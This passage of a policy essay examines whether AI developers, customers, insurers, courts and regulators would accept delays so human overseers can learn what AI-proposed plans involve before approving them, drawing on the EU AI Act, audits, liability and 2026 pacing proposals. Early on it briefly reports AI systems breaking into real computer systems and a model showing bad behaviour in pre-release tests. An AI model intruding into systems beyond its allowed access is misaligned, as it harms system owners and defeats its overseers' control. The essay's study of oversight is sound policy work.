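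On 18 November, OpenAI described pausing training and holding back models as steps it would continue to use whenever it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By then it had resumed training, and GPT-6.2 Astra had come out the day before.

Although Anthropic dropped its pledge, the pauses show that leading developers will accept delays of a few weeks at a time. The two training pauses total at most 25 days, enough for five of the five-day lessons in the earlier examples, taken one after another. The earlier chain of twenty such lessons would take four times as long.

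The circumstances were also unusually favourable to delay. Most of the pauses came after an AI had broken into real computer systems, so managers knew the danger was real. In the two-firm example, such an incident raises a firm's estimates of how likely and how damaging an accident would be. Teaching would have to happen before anything went wrong, when both estimates are lower. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI's own tests exposed the problem before the public release. But OpenAI still had specific evidence of bad behaviour, whereas a lesson delays every plan with an unfamiliar concept, including the many that turn out to be harmless.

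OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work during the same summer, so it isn't clear that either paused alone. Both also had incidents of their own to deal with before their leaders called for the industry to slow down together. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if its main rival did not slow down.

### Could understanding be a selling point?

A developer would find the delay easier to accept if teaching brought in customers. A hospital or grid operator might prefer an AI whose plans its own staff understand, since they have to deal with the results. If customers avoid developers who skip the teaching, it can be profitable even in a race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this idea. In its model, unsafe developers face some chance of exposure, and those exposed receive no benefit because nobody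 adopts their products.

Suppose that in the two-firm example, an exposed firm loses the whole market to its rival, unless the rival is exposed too, and that exposure comes too late to prevent an accident. If a firm that skips teaching has more than about a 41 percent chance of exposure, teaching becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Exposure has this effect because it rewards the firm that taught even when its rival deployed first, which making the shared accident worse could never do.

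Customers can put pressure on developers that skip the teaching only if they can find out which ones did and care enough to leave. A developer could help them find out by letting outsiders set the test and publish how well its overseers predicted the results. This would be much more informative than a statement that the overseers had completed their training.

The evidence on whether customers would care is mixed, and none of it concerns overseers of AI plans. Southwest negotiated a contract under which Boeing would compensate it if pilots needed more training, but training was expensive and Southwest wanted less of it. The foreign airlines that asked about simulators wanted more training, and Boeing discouraged them. Customers who pay for training will not necessarily see it as a benefit, especially if the supplier assures them that they already know enough.

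Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives examples from AI on both sides of this question. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and both competitors became more widely used, though Leike cautions that the products also differed in other ways. But most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without its training. On average, people even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

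Alignment made InstructGPT more useful by getting it to follow instructions, and OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra partly on how closely its documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions. Customers pay for an AI that does what they ask. Teaching them what a plan involves could have some of the same appeal if it prevents unwelcome surprises, but it also makes them wait. The grid operator might value the discovery about the industrial estate enough to accept a four-day lesson, but a customer who wants a spreadsheet probably would not accept that delay.

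Insurers could lower premiums for firms that teach, but only by as much as teaching reduces claims. In the two-firm example, teaching cuts a firm's average accident loss from 12 to 1.2, so an insurer could offer a discount of up to 10.8. That doesn't make up for losing an even chance at a market worth 100. An insurer would also need to know how many more harmful plans overseers catch after a lesson, which nobody has measured. No insurer appears to offer such a discount yet.

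Liability can do more, because courts can make a firm pay for harm to people outside the race. Catalini and colleagues' Runaway Risk Zone exists partly because firms can avoid paying for that harm. Suppose the firm that causes an accident must pay compensation on top of the 60 that each firm already loses. Once the compensation exceeds about 206, neither firm gains by skipping while the other teaches. Above 500, a firm does better to teach even if its rival skips, because winning without a lesson would cost more in compensation than the market is worth.

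But 500 is five times the value of the market, and a company can't pay more than it owns. A firm that would go bankrupt at 300 has no reason to fear a judgment for 500 any more than one for 300. Courts would also have to establish who caused the accident, possibly years later. Boeing fought to keep pilot training short even though it was a large company with a great deal to lose, in an industry where crashes are conspicuous and investigators usually find the cause.

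## Could law or agreement impose the delay on everyone?

A rule that binds every competitor removes the main reason to skip a lesson. If all must teach for five days, all launch five days later and none loses its place. In the two-firm example, each firm would expect 48.8 instead of 38, so both should want the rule, provided it really binds the other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI developers in similar terms in July. Their leaders increasingly thought progress might have to slow, but no company could slow down alone without falling behind.

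Companies would still move at different speeds under the rule. A company whose AI teaches well might finish in two days what takes its rivals five, so companies would compete to teach faster. That competition would help if they sped up by improving the lessons, but do harm if they did it by making the tests easier.

A shared delay also makes people wait longer for the results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing AI down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but also mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Any company not covered by the rule gains five days on those that are.

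### What European law asks of overseers

The closest existing law is probably the European Union's AI Act. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. Overseers must also be able to interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under *Article 26*, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

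Both duties concern the system as a whole, and neither article requires anyone to test the grid engineer. She could learn what her AI does well and badly, satisfy both articles, and approve the turbine plan without having heard of the interaction margin.

One paragraph of Article 14 does apply to individual decisions. When an AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law. So a law can delay each decision until qualified people have checked it, although comparing two faces doesn't require anyone to learn a new concept.

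The duties also cover only high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, names biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the listed fields. AI built into certain regulated products forms a separate group. The list of fields also covers safety components of the electricity supply. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The amendment's introductory text excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as optimising performance. The supplier of the grid operator's AI could argue that switching off turbines to save fuel is such a purpose, although that would be harder to argue for a system that also keeps the frequency steady.

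These duties do not apply yet. The main high-risk provisions were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Parliament and Council attribute the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, and those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

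A smaller change in the Omnibus is better evidence about the prospects for compulsory teaching. Since February 2025, the Act had required every organisation that supplies or uses AI to ensure that its staff were AI-literate. Under the Omnibus, these organisations need only support their staff's AI literacy, partly because the stricter duty was a burden on smaller companies. Legislators who found a general training duty too heavy would presumably hesitate to require a 20-hour lesson before each plan is approved.

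### What audits would have to add

American states have focused on companies that develop the most advanced models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The Decoder groups SB 315 with two earlier transparency bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Anthropic supported all three.

An auditor checks whether a company does what the law and the company's own policies require. If neither mentions teaching, even a thorough audit will leave it out. Illinois would have to require companies to teach and test overseers before they approve a plan, and then have auditors check a sample of the tests. Rules about auditors like California's could determine who is competent and independent enough to run the tests, but another law would have to make the tests compulsory.

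A legislature would also have to decide which plans need a lesson. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Singapore's government with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. A teach-then-approve law would need a fifth trigger, for plans that depend on a concept the overseer hasn't learned. That would make the law harder to apply, because the same plan could need a lesson at one company but not at another.

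The Consensus does not recommend anything so demanding, and it presents itself as a statement of technical priorities rather than a policy document. It advises developers to build interfaces that let reviewers understand an agent's planning. It also cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a person. Bengio and colleagues warn that governance lags behind the way organisations grant agents autonomy, but they want oversight at carefully chosen moments. A law requiring lessons for a few kinds of plan would fit their advice much better than one requiring them for every unfamiliar plan.

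### Proposals to slow down together

The joint 2026 proposals are about the pace of AI development rather than teaching overseers, but they show how much delay companies and governments might accept together.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. In the letter, which appears in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories argue that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier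 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they call for neither a stop nor a pause.

In a letter of 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

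Amodei's essay followed that month with three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
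- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Embedded evaluators would be well placed to enforce a teaching rule, because they could sit in on lessons and tests instead of reading about them afterwards. The agreement among companies is harder. Amodei accepts that some forms of it are legally difficult and need government support, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

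He thinks that slowing down might gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. In one extra year, an overseer with 30 hours a week for study could take about 75 lessons of 20 hours each. But her employer would have to use the extra time for teaching, and existing models would keep producing plans for her to judge.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei. But he said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors in November.

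That month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei proposes five principles and means them as a minimum. He opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws like Illinois's.

Governments have agreed to less than a delay for everyone. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its auditors could check whether a company taught its overseers only if the company had promised to teach them.

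Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. An incident channel is useful once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't oblige either country to delay anything.

The US government has nevertheless forced companies to withhold models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. The government could therefore also hold back a model for a five-day lesson. Delaying the thousands of plans that a company's agents carry out internally would be much harder, because officials don't see them.

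Amodei proposed a permanent version of this power in June. Under his proposal, outside experts would have to test models for four kinds of risk, and a government agency could block any model that failed. His example was the FAA's inspection of aircraft. But the FAA also approved the two-hour course for the 737 MAX, so a regulator with the power to block a product may still not require enough teaching.

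### The case against a slowdown

Trump treats AI as a contest between countries. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Associated Press reported his promise in September never to "stifle" AI. If a rule bound only American companies, and Chinese companies were only a few days behind, the United States could lose its lead during a five-day lesson. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to have that effect. The objection therefore depends partly on the size of the gap, which people can measure, and partly on how much a narrower lead would matter.

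China's *Global Times* newspaper, by contrast, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Both governments would need to believe that a shared rule wasn't a trick to help the other side.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. That example is a reasonable argument for leaving decisions to the people who know each model best, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic support it. The argument is weaker for teaching, which has to happen before anyone has found a problem.

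Strict rules could also favor large companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected Amodei's June proposal to revive accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. A teaching rule could entrench large companies even if nobody intended it to. A company with a hundred overseers can afford simulators, examiners and a specialist for each field, while a start-up with two might have to stop work whenever one took a lesson. Exempting small companies would solve this, but their AIs can also propose dangerous plans.

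A legal duty to teach would also cause delay, mostly to harmless plans. Under the earlier decision rule, the delay can still be worthwhile when the possible harm is large enough, but a law that ignored the size of the harm would waste a lot of time.

### Certificates and understanding

If the law requires 20 hours of training, companies will produce certificates for 20 hours. An inspector can count those hours but can't see what an overseer understands. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, makes a similar point about Article 14, distinguishing a record that oversight occurred from evidence of what it was like at a particular decision. If a doctor overrides an AI's recommendation, the hospital may have a record of the override six months later but no record of what the doctor saw.

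Under a teaching rule, a company could usefully keep a record of the test itself, with the situations it gave the overseer, her predictions and the simulator's results. An inspector would learn far more from that file than from a certificate, but only if the company had chosen hard situations.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for testing overseers independently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses individual reactor operators, who must pass a written examination and an operating test that includes work on a simulator. Once licensed, they take an operating test every year. This works partly because a reactor changes little, so examiners can use what they know for decades. Each new concept an AI teaches needs a new test, and the examiner may know no more about it than the overseer did before being taught.

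A prediction test like the grid engineer's partly avoids this problem, because the examiner only has to compare her answers with the simulator's. He can see that she was wrong without understanding the interaction margin. But he might not think to test the grid with its main line out of service. He could let the honest AI suggest difficult cases and add others at random.

One examiner for the whole industry would stop companies from making their own tests easier. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a similar arrangement for dangerous capabilities, in which one auditor evaluates several developers' models and the developers agree to pause if any model fails. It also covers an agreement among developers, a legal requirement, and voluntary pauses backed by public pressure. Under teach-then-approve oversight, an overseer's failed test could trigger the pause, and only the plan in question would have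 to stop.

**Re-examining a sample.** Inspectors could also question overseers again about a sample of approved plans. The nearest precedent may be the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Its staff choose a sample of finished audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign. They concluded that the auditor did not in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023. They choose many risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Still, the result suggests that re-examining signed work can reveal many problems.

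Suppose a company approves 1,000 plans a year and inspectors choose 30 at random. If overseers approved 10 percent of the plans without understanding them, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those plans. At 1 percent, the chance would be 26 percent. Asking questions for an hour about each sampled plan would take 30 hours. If the inspector also needed a 20-hour lesson on each, the total would be 630 hours, so the time needed for inspections would also depend on how much inspectors have to learn.

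The overseer may also have forgotten some of what she knew when she approved the plan. Inspectors would have to question her within days or compare her with colleagues who took the same lesson and were known to have understood it at the time.

When inspections are rare, penalties must be heavy to deter evasion. In the two-firm example, skipping the lesson gains a firm up to 50. If inspectors catch one evasion in four, the fine must exceed 200, twice the value of the market, to make skipping unprofitable on average. Suspending a company's right to start new plans might be a better deterrent than a fine it could never pay.

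American securities law has a precedent for holding approvers liable. Directors who sign the document with which a company offers shares to the public can be liable if it is misleading. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the court held that a director's liability didn't depend on whether he had read or understood the document. The directors could defend themselves only by showing that they had investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what they signed.

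A similar law for AI plans would give overseers a strong reason to insist on a proper lesson. Catalini and colleagues argue for liability rules that make firms bear the risk of rare disasters, so that reckless companies don't outcompete careful ones. But personal liability could make an overseer too cautious. She would be liable for a bad plan but gain little from a good one, so she might reject good plans or demand lessons she didn't need. Her employer could insure her against claims, which would reduce her fear but also weaken her reason to be careful. Insurers would have trouble setting the premium because, as Bengio and colleagues note, methods for pricing an agent's failures and deciding who is responsible are still at an early stage.

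Courts would also need a way to decide whether the person who approved a plan had understood it. Passing an independent test would be an obvious defence. But companies would want the easiest test that would satisfy a judge, so liability would work best alongside independent examiners.

### Countries and models outside the rule

Even a well-enforced national law wouldn't cover companies in other countries, which could skip the lessons. An international agreement would need a way to catch those that did. Bengio and colleagues recommend research on hardware that would let companies or even governments prove they were keeping their commitments without revealing trade secrets. Such hardware might show that a training run had stopped or stayed within a limit on computing power, but not that an overseer had learned anything during the pause.

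Countries might therefore find it easier to agree on a waiting period than on teaching. In the United States, for example, companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days before completing it. If every AI developer had to wait five days before starting certain kinds of plan, skipping a five-day lesson would save no time. Some companies would spend the five days doing nothing, but competition would no longer be a reason not to teach. The wait would delay every plan in the category, including those whose overseers already understood them.

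Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to cover. Bengio and colleagues put them 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the capability. If the leading developers each lost 100 days to a chain of lessons, a three-month lead would disappear and a one-year lead would shrink to about nine months. If they lost another 100 days with every new generation of models and the open-weight developers didn't slow down, even the one-year lead would be gone by the fourth generation.

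The followers might slow down too, since some learn from the leaders' models, often through *distillation*, which trains one model on another's answers. Amodei wants to restrict unauthorised distillation and exports of advanced chips to China, so that a slowdown at home doesn't let China overtake. These measures could preserve the lead that gives developers time for teaching, though they would also make China less likely to see the rule as fair. Willison reports Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

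For some uses, the law can apply to whoever carries out the plan instead of whoever made the model. A regulator could require a grid operator to teach its engineers before it approves a plan, whether the plan came from OpenAI's latest model or a free downloaded one. Regulators could attach the same condition to the licences that hospitals, banks and airlines need. Licence conditions would not reach a criminal gang, or a developer using a downloaded model to build a better one in a country that never signed the agreement, because neither has a licence.
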